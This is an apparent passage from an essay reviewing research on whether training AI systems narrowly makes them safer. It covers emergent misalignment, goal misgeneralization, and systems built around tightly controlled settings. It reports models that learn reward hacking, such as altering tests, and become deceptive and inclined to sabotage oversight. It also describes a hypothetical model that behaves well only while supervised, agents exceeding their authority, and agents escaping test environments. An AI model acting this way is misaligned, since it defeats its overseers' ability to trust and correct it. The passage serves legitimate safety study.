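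Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the model apparently generalized from the intention behind the code.

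In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect outside programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Bad advice in any of the fields made the model misbehave generally, while good advice did not. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one field. This too caused broad misalignment in many of the fields, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. They took this as a sign that the model already represented something like general misbehaviour, and that training only had to strengthen it.

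These experiments taught bad behaviour deliberately. Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly, is a more realistic danger because it can arise by accident. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests that check its program. When the OpenAI researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the training used for a developer's actual products, could lead to emergent misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in programming, still describes its generalization beyond code as an open question. This matters for limiting training environments because a developer might consider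 a set of coding environments safely narrow.

Models differ widely in how far the effect spreads. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 data sets each, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using only questions outside the subject of the training data. On their scale, 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 means the model always misbehaves. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same questions scored close to 0.

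The highest and lowest results may both have causes other than susceptibility. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each data set. The middle of the range is still informative, because four models fall between 0.197 and 0.236.

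The fine-tuning method also affects how narrow the effects of training are. Many of these studies use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added connections. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero as the rank rose. A developer may therefore be able to keep the effects of fine-tuning narrow by giving the model more freedom to change, although the evidence comes from one family of models.

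### Why the general change can be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general malice is easier for a model to learn than writing bad code, even though writing bad code is only a small part of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared a narrow and a general solution to the same training data and found the general one much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability.

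Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues then looked for a way to steer training towards the narrow solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying the schedule for the size of each training step. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved on unrelated questions.

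The OpenAI researchers attribute this to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. To predict text from the internet, a model has to represent the many villains, cynics and comedians in it. If training rewards bad car advice, the quickest way to produce it may be to strengthen a character who gives bad advice about everything. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity they call a toxic persona, which was strongest on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

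Nadaf found a similar structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention did not separate the narrow lesson from its general effects. The result also comes from a single model.

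*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because the OpenAI researchers found similar effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Both processes may contribute. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to manipulation and role-play and weakened those linked to refusal and empathy.

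A common objection to this research is that nobody trains real products only on narrow data. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minder and colleagues consider such training an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data. The objection is reassuring for most developers, but a developer who practised task restriction would deliberately train only on narrow data.

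In these experiments a disposition spreads, whereas Xi and colleagues measured competence when they found weak transfer between agent environments. An unfamiliar environment may require skills that training never taught, but giving malicious answers to new questions requires no new skill, since the model can already imitate how malicious people talk. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore change what a model is disposed to do in unfamiliar settings while barely changing its competence there.

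### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Very narrow training can also improve a model's performance on other tasks when the model already has most of the competence they require. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single problem each. Each copy attempted its problem repeatedly and earned a reward of 1 whenever its final answer matched the stored one. One of the problems was a simple algebra exercise about the pressure of wind on a sail.

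Training on another single problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score it reached by training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. The average across six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent with the one problem and to 35.9 percent with the full set. Within 100 training steps, the model solved whichever of the two problems it was trained on almost every time, but it kept improving at other problems for more than a thousand steps after that.

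Almost any problem worked, as long as the model could sometimes solve it, and training on a problem from one branch of mathematics often improved performance in others. Performance also improved modestly outside mathematics. On the easier part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score rose from 48.0 to 52.0 percent after training on the sail problem, but fell to 42.2 percent after training on all 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later reported that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

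The model seems to have learned very little from the sail problem, although the result looks like the most extreme counterexample to premise 2. The training set had no diversity, and the improvement was general. But before training, the model already reached the last step with high probability, and 58 percent of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The stored answer was 12.8, so the reward favoured a slightly wrong number. Part of the improvement came from the model learning to present its answers in the required format, which was also true of training on the full set.

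The most telling result came when Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the model only to vary its outputs more, with no reward for correct answers. Its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points in the single-problem result above. This training contained no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes this argument about reinforcement learning for reasoning in general, reporting that the lines of reasoning a model produces after such training were already among those it could produce before. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90 percent, the model looks far more capable to a user who asks only once, although it could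 already find the solution before training. The range of problems a model can solve at all often shrinks during this training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the claim, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities when the training follows a curriculum. The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where pretraining text contains many worked solutions.

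### Restricting only the later stages

If fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, a developer who restricts only fine-tuning can control which abilities the model uses readily but has much less control over which ones it has. Premise 2 could then be true of fine-tuning and still offer little protection, because narrow fine-tuning might add no flexible control to a model that already has the main ingredients for it. Pretraining may also have made search easy to learn, in which case a little variety in later training could be enough to produce it.

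Restricting fine-tuning would probably still hold back some of the practical skills an agent needs, at least until someone trained the model further. A model that can reason through a mathematics problem may be bad at pursuing a goal over hundreds of steps in a changing environment, and written text rarely records that kind of work in full. Barber and Denain reported that developers who want more capable models are short of diverse, high-quality environments. Developers would hardly need these environments if pretraining had already taught models everything an agent needs.

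The amount of further training a model needs to show a broader ability is therefore a useful measure of how narrow it is. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens did not fully restore knowledge that had been left out of pretraining, but a single mathematics problem was enough to bring out an ability that pretraining had already supplied. Dispositions can also change with very little training. The OpenAI researchers almost eliminated the misalignment of their insecure-code model with 120 examples of secure code, and examples of good health advice worked nearly as well. These experiments involve different abilities and models, so the comparison is rough. But developers could test agency in the same way, by counting how many examples or attempts a supposedly narrow model needs before it acts competently in an unfamiliar environment.

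If the number is small, the model stays narrow only as long as its developer controls who can train it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, but customers may still draw out some general abilities with a well-written prompt. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the learned values that determine its behaviour, anyone with modest resources can retrain it, and the company cannot recall the copies.

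A more durable restriction would have to cover pretraining. This seems feasible for jobs such as driving, where developers can collect suitable data without including unrelated human activities. It is much harder for jobs that people do in language, because the text from which a model learns to handle customers or draft contracts also describes people pursuing all kinds of goals. Developers have not yet demonstrated a way to make a model competent at those jobs while keeping it narrow.

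## What narrow training does to robustness and to learned goals

Even if a developer managed to build a capable but narrow system, it might not be safe. The strongest objection to task restriction is that narrowness may cause failures as bad as those it prevents, which would make Premise 4 false. When its surroundings change, a system trained on little variety may make dangerous mistakes, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

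### Dangerous mistakes after perfect training

In an early study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a limited number of environments and counted how often they caused catastrophes in new ones. The environments were more like different levels of one game than games with different rules. Agents that performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously in a new environment. In a gridworld, a simple world made of squares, standard agents did not reliably avoid catastrophes even when they performed almost optimally in 1,000 training environments.

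Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained several networks to estimate the value of each action and combined the estimates, since disagreement between the networks suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. They also trained a separate classifier to recognize dangerous actions. In the gridworld, these remedies greatly reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. In the platform game CoinRun, similar methods made no significant difference. The networks' disagreement did help predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps, so an operator could use it to decide when to step in.

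These agents were small and had no pretraining, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail. They do show that an agent can fail dangerously without pursuing a wrong goal. So the assumption that clumsy failures are usually less harmful than skilful ones depends on what the system controls.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun to show the other kind of failure. They trained agents on 100,000 different levels and rewarded them only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, apparently because they had learned to move right.

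The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place on some of the levels. Moving the coin on just 2 percent of levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) made the failure far less common, and moving it on more levels reduced the failure further. The agents had learned to cope with new obstacles because the original 100,000 levels were varied, but they could not learn from that variety that the coin mattered.

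Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over just the last fifth of each level during training was enough for agents to collect coins placed anywhere. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variation. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. It kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area in training.

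In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Training had not determined whether the goal was yellow things or lines.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues in a three-dimensional world allows a direct comparison between clumsy and skilful failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it and earned a large negative reward, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1. This supports the assumption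 that skilful failure is worse, at least where doing nothing is fairly safe.

To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, $\tau$. They say that a goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the agent is applying fixed reactions to what it senses, averaged over possible sets of reactions. They tested the method on paths they had constructed in a gridworld. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route, the probability was 0.07. A developer practising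 task restriction would want such a test because it distinguishes the failure the proposal tolerates from the one it is meant to prevent. However, the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

### When the agent changes its own surroundings

An agent can also end up in unfamiliar circumstances without anyone moving it to a new environment. In Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, colliding with a monster destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterward.

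The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so it made sense to keep collecting shields throughout the shortest training episodes. In the longer test, agents trained on those episodes often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered the period without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

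All these agents trained in one environment with one set of rules, and longer episodes were enough to correct the goal. This is encouraging for task restriction because the correction required no new environments. But the agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by destroying the monsters, so an operator who tries to keep the deployment setting fixed must also consider how the system will change it.

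A second gridworld makes this problem clearer. An agent earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test, and the rules and reward stay the same throughout. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agents cut down every tree and never recovered.

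### Why low diversity leaves the goal undetermined

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the underlying problem precisely. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of conditions that an agent meets in training, $U$ the objective that training rewards, and $\tilde U$ some other objective. Training has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two if

$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S},$$

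where $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ is the set of policies that are optimal for $U$ under condition $\sigma$. In other words, the best ways to achieve one objective are also the best ways to achieve the other, everywhere in training.

They prove that this ambiguity is dangerous under two further conditions. The other objective must call for behaviour that scores very badly on $U$ in some situation outside training, and the training method must be able to produce any agent that is fully capable in training. The method may then produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective in that situation.

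Adding training conditions to $\mathcal{S}$ can rule out rival objectives but never add any, so training with few conditions tends to leave more rivals. A new condition rules out a rival only if the rival would call for different behaviour there. Training on 100,000 CoinRun levels did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "move right" because the coin was always at the end of the level.

Under the strict definition, a single level with the coin elsewhere would be enough to separate the two goals. Real training does not find perfectly optimal policies, so it needs more than one such level. If one level in 1,000 has its coin elsewhere, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1 percent of its reward, and the training signal against that behavior is weak. Much the same happened with the monsters. Even the 25-step agents received rewards for apples and never for shields, which was enough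 information to separate the two goals, but an agent could score well without using it.

The theorem shows only that misgeneralization can happen. Its frequency depends on which objectives are easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or provide more frequent signs of progress. In one of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When placed in levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, even though half were useless.

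### A dilemma for task restriction

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to teach robust skills, and some substitute goal must produce the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior later. Together with the argument about ambiguity, these prerequisites suggest a dilemma, though this is an inference from several results and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

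| Diversity of training | What the agent learns | Main danger in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | memorized responses | clumsy failure |
| Intermediate | robust skills, with the goal still undetermined | competent pursuit of the wrong goal |
| High | robust skills, with the goal better determined | competence in many more settings |

Task restriction aims for very low diversity, but a system may need the intermediate level to do useful work. If so, restricting training only partly could produce a more dangerous system than restricting it severely, and perhaps a more dangerous one than training broadly.

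The experiments fit the first two rows well. Agents trained on few CoinRun levels did poorly on new levels, and agents trained on many levels with the coin in a fixed place did well on new levels but ignored the coin. The third row is less certain. Moving the coin on a small share of levels corrected the goal in most cases, yet the resulting agent could still only play CoinRun. Determining which goal an agent learns can therefore take much less variety, and a different kind, than making it competent in new environments.

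This offers a way out of the dilemma for a developer who knows which goals the agent might confuse. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had built the confusion into the game. Without that knowledge, a developer can only add variety and hope some of it is the right kind, but the added variety may also make the agent more generally competent.

Pretrained language models make the dilemma worse because they are already highly competent before narrow training begins. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to request their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given $6 + 2$, it responded, "What's 6?" The instructions called for an answer once all the values were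 known, but the examples were also consistent with the goal of always asking at least one question. Shah and colleagues did not retrain Gopher, so the result shows only that narrow examples in a prompt can mislead a capable model. Narrow fine-tuning may carry the same danger.

### Choosing environments that reveal a wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to find useful variety without knowing the likely confusion in advance. A second program continually adjusts the training environments to make the agent's regret as large as possible, while the agent learns to reduce it. If $V^*_\theta$ is the best achievable reward in environment $\theta$ and $V^\pi_\theta$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns there, the aim is

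$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \left[ V^*_\theta - V^\pi_\theta \right].$$

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose an agent in CoinRun always runs to the right, and the second program can choose among three levels:

| Level | Best possible reward | Agent's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin on a side platform | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin sealed behind a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

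The level with the side platform has the highest regret and is also the one that separates the two goals. A program that selected levels only for low reward might choose the one with the sealed coin, which would teach the agent nothing. The paper reports that choosing training environments for high regret reduces goal misgeneralization, whereas choosing them for low reward can leave it in place when some environments offer little reward even to the best agent. As of 2025, nobody had studied whether choosing environments for maximum diversity would also reduce it.

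A developer practising task restriction could use this method within one environment, keeping the rules fixed while the program searches for revealing situations. However, the program can only choose situations it can generate, and the developer must be able to score the agent correctly in all of them. High regret can also mean that the agent lacks a skill, in which case the method would teach that skill and may make the agent more competent than the developer wanted.

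### Whether safe behaviour spreads as easily as ability

The dilemma assumes that broad training at least improves the agent's goals. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that safety will keep up with ability. The researchers trained some agents to imitate a teacher that performed tasks safely and others to imitate one that ignored safety, then compared how closely the agents matched their teachers on new tasks.

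In one experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different locations by imitating teachers. The safe teachers either avoided forbidden areas or were trained to withstand the worst disturbances. In another, a Llama model with a billion parameters learned to manage customer records by imitating GPT-5.2, whose instructions either included or omitted safety rules. One rule required GPT-5.2 to notify the user before saving personal information. Lower numbers mean closer imitation and are comparable only within each experiment.

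| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The safe teachers were only slightly harder to imitate than the other teachers on the training tasks. On new tasks, the quadcopter's error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the other kind. The language model's error rose by 57 percent from training tasks to new ones with the safe teacher, compared with 7 percent with the other teacher.

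Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. If a quadcopter's destination moves by a metre, for example, the direct route hardly changes. But if a forbidden area lies in between, the safe route may switch from one side of it to the other. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio of a change in the best behaviour to the change in the task that caused it. Extrapolation is generally harder for learners when this constant is high.

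They proved a result about the constant for simple control systems, where safety means withstanding disturbances. In a one-dimensional case with the other coefficients set to 1, their bound reduces to

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{1}{6|A|}\,\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

$K$ is the rule that gives the best controller for each task, and $|A|$ is the fraction of any deviation that remains after one step if the controller does nothing. With $|A| = 0.05$, the safe rule is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. With $|A| = 0.2$, the lower bound is 0.83, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe rule is more sensitive, though it consistently was in the researchers' simulations.

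The study is limited to imitation learning, and its error measures distance from the teacher's actions rather than the number of unsafe acts. An agent could stray far from a cautious teacher's route and still stay out of the forbidden area.

If the result holds more widely, it supports using systems only on tasks they trained on, where safe behaviour was almost as easy to learn as unsafe behaviour. But it also means that partly broadening the training could make ability generalise further than safe behaviour, which is the danger in the middle row of the dilemma.

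*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares language-model agents trained only to complete tasks with agents also trained to respect limits on their authority. The agents trained only to complete tasks did more permitted work than the original model but also committed more profitable violations, and both effects carried over to a version with different documents and tools. Safety training reduced violations in that version and on 24 new tasks that varied the wording and extent of the permission. The safety-trained agents also used wider permission when they had it, so the training had not simply made them cautious.

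The two studies may be compatible. The version with new documents and tools kept the same underlying dynamics and the same meaning of authorization, so the agents could apply one rule throughout. The quadcopter had to find a different safe route for each destination. Safe behaviour may generalize well when the same rule remains correct and poorly when the agent has to work out what is safe in each new case.

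### Broadening the training for alignment

Some alignment researchers would respond to these problems by broadening training specifically in areas that matter for safety. Developers would add scenarios about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control or how to respond to a chance to gain power. They would also vary the setting, length and irrelevant details of each scenario. The alternative is to train a model to behave well in conversations and small tasks and hope the good behavior extends to much more serious decisions. The added scenarios would mostly teach the model which option to choose, so they might shape its goals without making it much more capable.

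One objection is that a capable model may recognize the scenarios as artificial and behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Some researchers suspect that this kind of training had that effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. A model can also distinguish the goal of being honest in general from the goal of being honest when someone can check. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical deceptive model that behaves exactly as intended throughout training because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. As long as the model can tell that it is under supervision, adding scenarios may never separate the two goals.

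Human judgement sets another limit. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI system learns to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer scores its answers. Reporting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward as long as the engineer is right. If developers leave out code that is too subtle for the engineer to judge, training still rewards both equally. If they include it and the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, the theorem implies that every fully capable agent will predict the verdict. Adding difficult ethical scenarios could backfire in the same way if people consistently misjudge them.

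Another objection is that a process able to generate good responses to new dilemmas could make the decisions itself. Supporters can reply that running such a process for every decision would be slow and expensive. They can add that training builds the process's conclusions into the model, whereas a sufficiently capable model might find ways around written instructions.

Developers also have to anticipate which variations will matter. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants and misleads her about the risk of infection, because its training never separated her preferences from her habits. Few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in training. Fewer things can change for a system with one narrow job, but its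 developer still has to know which changes could expose a wrong goal.

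## Doing useful work with narrow systems in controlled settings

A narrow system does one job under familiar conditions, which is a small part of what people want from AI. According to premise 5, such systems can still do enough of the useful work. Proponents could make this true by adapting the surroundings to suit each system, or by combining many narrow systems to cover a wide range of jobs.

### Building the setting around the machine

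A dishwasher can work without a person's dexterity because its designers built a waterproof box around the few things it can do. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping, after the envelope of an industrial robot, the space the robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued that people had been enveloping the world for decades without fully realizing it. He thought driverless vehicles were improving because their surroundings increasingly suited them, not because they had become intelligent.

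Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explains why enveloping works. He distinguishes a task's complexity (how much computation it takes) from its difficulty (how much skill it takes). Tying a shoelace takes few steps but a lot of skill, while washing dishes takes many steps and little skill. Machines cope well with complexity but badly with difficulty, so designers should turn difficult tasks into complex ones. Nike did this for self-lacing shoes by putting a sensor, a motor and a system of cables inside the shoe instead of building a robot with nimble fingers.

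Enveloping can also make training easier. The rules of chess define every possible move, so the chess program AlphaZero could generate its own practice by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. The rules of football only limit what players do with a ball, so nobody can generate realistic matches from the rules alone. If designers can make a job more like chess, developers can generate unlimited practice for a system under the same rules as the job.

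Floridi describes a trade-off in which more capable machines need less enveloping. Task restriction pushes developers towards more enveloping, because a deliberately limited system needs more help from its surroundings. This may be feasible in some places but not in others. Floridi thinks a driverless shuttle is plausible at an airport, where the operator controls nearly everything. He doubts that one could replace his village's school bus, whose driver has to cope with snow and country roads without a satellite signal.

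### Enveloping as a safety rule

Floridi used enveloping to explain when machines succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, argues that enveloping should also determine when people may use them. Nobody can fully explain how a modern AI system reaches a decision, but Robbins thinks this is tolerable if people know what data the system was trained on, what inputs it can receive, what its function is, what outputs it can produce, and what boundaries limit the situations it encounters.

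One of Robbins's examples is Cortis, a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. It has two possible outputs, so anyone can list the ways it might go wrong. A false alarm could send an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it. If the program misses a real cardiac arrest, Robbins says, the call proceeds as it would have without the program. This assumes that operators don't become less attentive because they rely on it, but even if they do, the list of possible harms is short. Robbins contrasts the program with an imaginary hospital robot that looks at arriving patients, talks to them and decides who sees a doctor first. Its inputs are so varied that nobody could anticipate all the ways it might hurt people.

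A system with unpredictable inputs can also be acceptable if its outputs are harmless. If AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, received live video from security cameras all over the world, it would still only output legal moves.

Robbins's rule restricts how people use a system, so even a very general model would satisfy much of it if it could only answer "true" or "false" to one kind of question. Narrow training would add protection if the envelope failed, because the system would have few abilities to use outside its setting. Robbins acknowledges that his rule would exclude general AI, which he considered too remote in 2019 to deserve attention. General-purpose assistants are now in everyday use, and most would fail his test because their inputs and functions are open-ended.

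Knowing what data a system trained on can also show which people it will work poorly for. Robbins notes that developers trained skin-cancer detectors mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and that the detectors work poorly on darker skin. A hospital could keep such a detector within its envelope by using it only on fair-skinned patients, but then it wouldn't help anyone else.

### Where driverless cars may go

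Driverless cars are a hard case for Robbins. A fully enveloped road would have no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Its signs would transmit signals to the cars, and the cars would be unable to leave it. If such a road is too expensive or impractical, he concludes, using the cars would be unethical.

The industry has instead settled on a partial envelope called an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a manufacturer has designed an automated vehicle to work, such as particular roads, speeds, hours and weather. Waymo runs driverless taxis only within a mapped service area in each of its cities, and for years it kept ordinary passengers' trips off freeways. A taxi that cannot leave its area is still useful to people who travel within it, which supports premise 5.

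However, these cars are less narrow than a dishwasher. A city street contains cyclists, roadworks and people who step out from behind parked vans, so a car needs a lot of flexibility even within its permitted area. The boundary means the developer doesn't have to prepare the car for mountain passes, but the car must still be ready for surprises. The company can also expand the boundary to include more streets and conditions as testing progresses.

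Enveloping also affects people who never chose to use the machine. Floridi warned that technology might force people to adjust to surroundings designed for machines. Robbins imagines governments spending road budgets on infrastructure for driverless cars while the roads crumble for everyone who can't afford such a car.

### How a stable setting becomes unstable

A stable setting improves safety mainly because test results continue to apply. If a system handles 3,000 typical cases without a serious error, its developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000, as long as future cases resemble those in the test. But if just 2 percent of future cases are of a new kind, and the system gets a fifth of them wrong, these cases alone produce 4 errors per 1,000 cases overall, which testing on the original cases would never have revealed.

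Users can introduce new cases without meaning to. In 2018, a woman reported that her Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled assistant, had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. Amazon said the device had mistaken parts of the conversation for a series of commands. Robbins points out that Amazon sold the Echo with the slogan "just ask" and that its owners could not know what it might do. A system with a narrow job can face the same problem if its users can type or say anything.

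Some narrow systems face adversaries who change the inputs on purpose. Robbins lists spam filters and fraud detectors among the successful enveloped systems, and their outputs are limited. But spammers rewrite their messages when a filter starts blocking them, so the filter's designers cannot keep its inputs stable. A narrow system for this kind of work needs frequent retraining even though its task never changes.

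Slow drift is easier to miss. Suppose an insurer uses a system that estimates car repairs from photographs. Over several years, manufacturers put more sensors in bumpers, and a dent that was once cheap to fix becomes expensive. Each month's claims look much like the previous month's, so nobody notices until the estimates are badly wrong. The insurer can guard against this by regularly comparing a sample of estimates with the final bills.

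The system may also change its setting, as the tree-chopping agent did when it became skilled enough to clear its forest. If the insurer automatically pays claims below \$1,000, garages may learn to submit bills for \$950. The system's decisions would then have changed the claims it receives, even though its software stayed the same.

Sometimes the boundary doesn't hold at all. In 2026, several AI developers found that supposedly closed test environments had let agents reach outside systems.

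An operator can handle some of these problems by making the system stop and call a person whenever a case looks unfamiliar. This works better in jobs where pausing does little harm, so a narrow system is easier to control there. An insurance claim can wait until morning, but a car on a freeway has to do something safe within seconds.

### Comprehensive AI services

Enveloping makes one system useful in one place, whereas Drexler's comprehensive AI services would combine many systems to cover nearly everything a general agent could do. In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thinks AI development already works roughly this way and should continue to.

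In the full report, Drexler uses language translation as an example of a service. The system receives text, returns a translation, and the task ends. It doesn't need a goal for what happens to the text afterwards, however much knowledge of the world it has. Drexler also separates developing systems from using them. A translation system doesn't need the machinery for training translation systems, and a finished version that stays the same during use is easier to test thoroughly.

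Nobody can build a service in advance for every possible task, so Drexler proposes automating research and development as another set of services that can create new ones. Some would interpret a client's request and ask for clarification, while others would propose designs and build, test, monitor and upgrade the new system. He pictures all possible tasks as a space covered with tiles, where each tile is a service. When a task falls into a gap, slower and more expensive development services create a new tile. The collection can keep growing to handle new kinds of work without a general agent or any single service that has every ability.

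Drexler accepts that a service might learn from a huge range of text, or from open-ended exploration, as long as its eventual task is bounded. He therefore doesn't insist on narrow training, although Hubinger and colleagues cited his idea in support of it. He expects that making a service efficient will remove the abilities its job doesn't need. In his view, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

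Language models have since weakened this argument. The same general-purpose model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a trip, and its unused abilities generally add nothing to the cost of running it. Michaud and colleagues found in pruning experiments that these abilities can also be hard to remove. A company can build many bounded services from one general model, which makes the collection cheaper and more useful, but the services are narrow only in the tasks the company gives them.

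### An insurance claim in five steps

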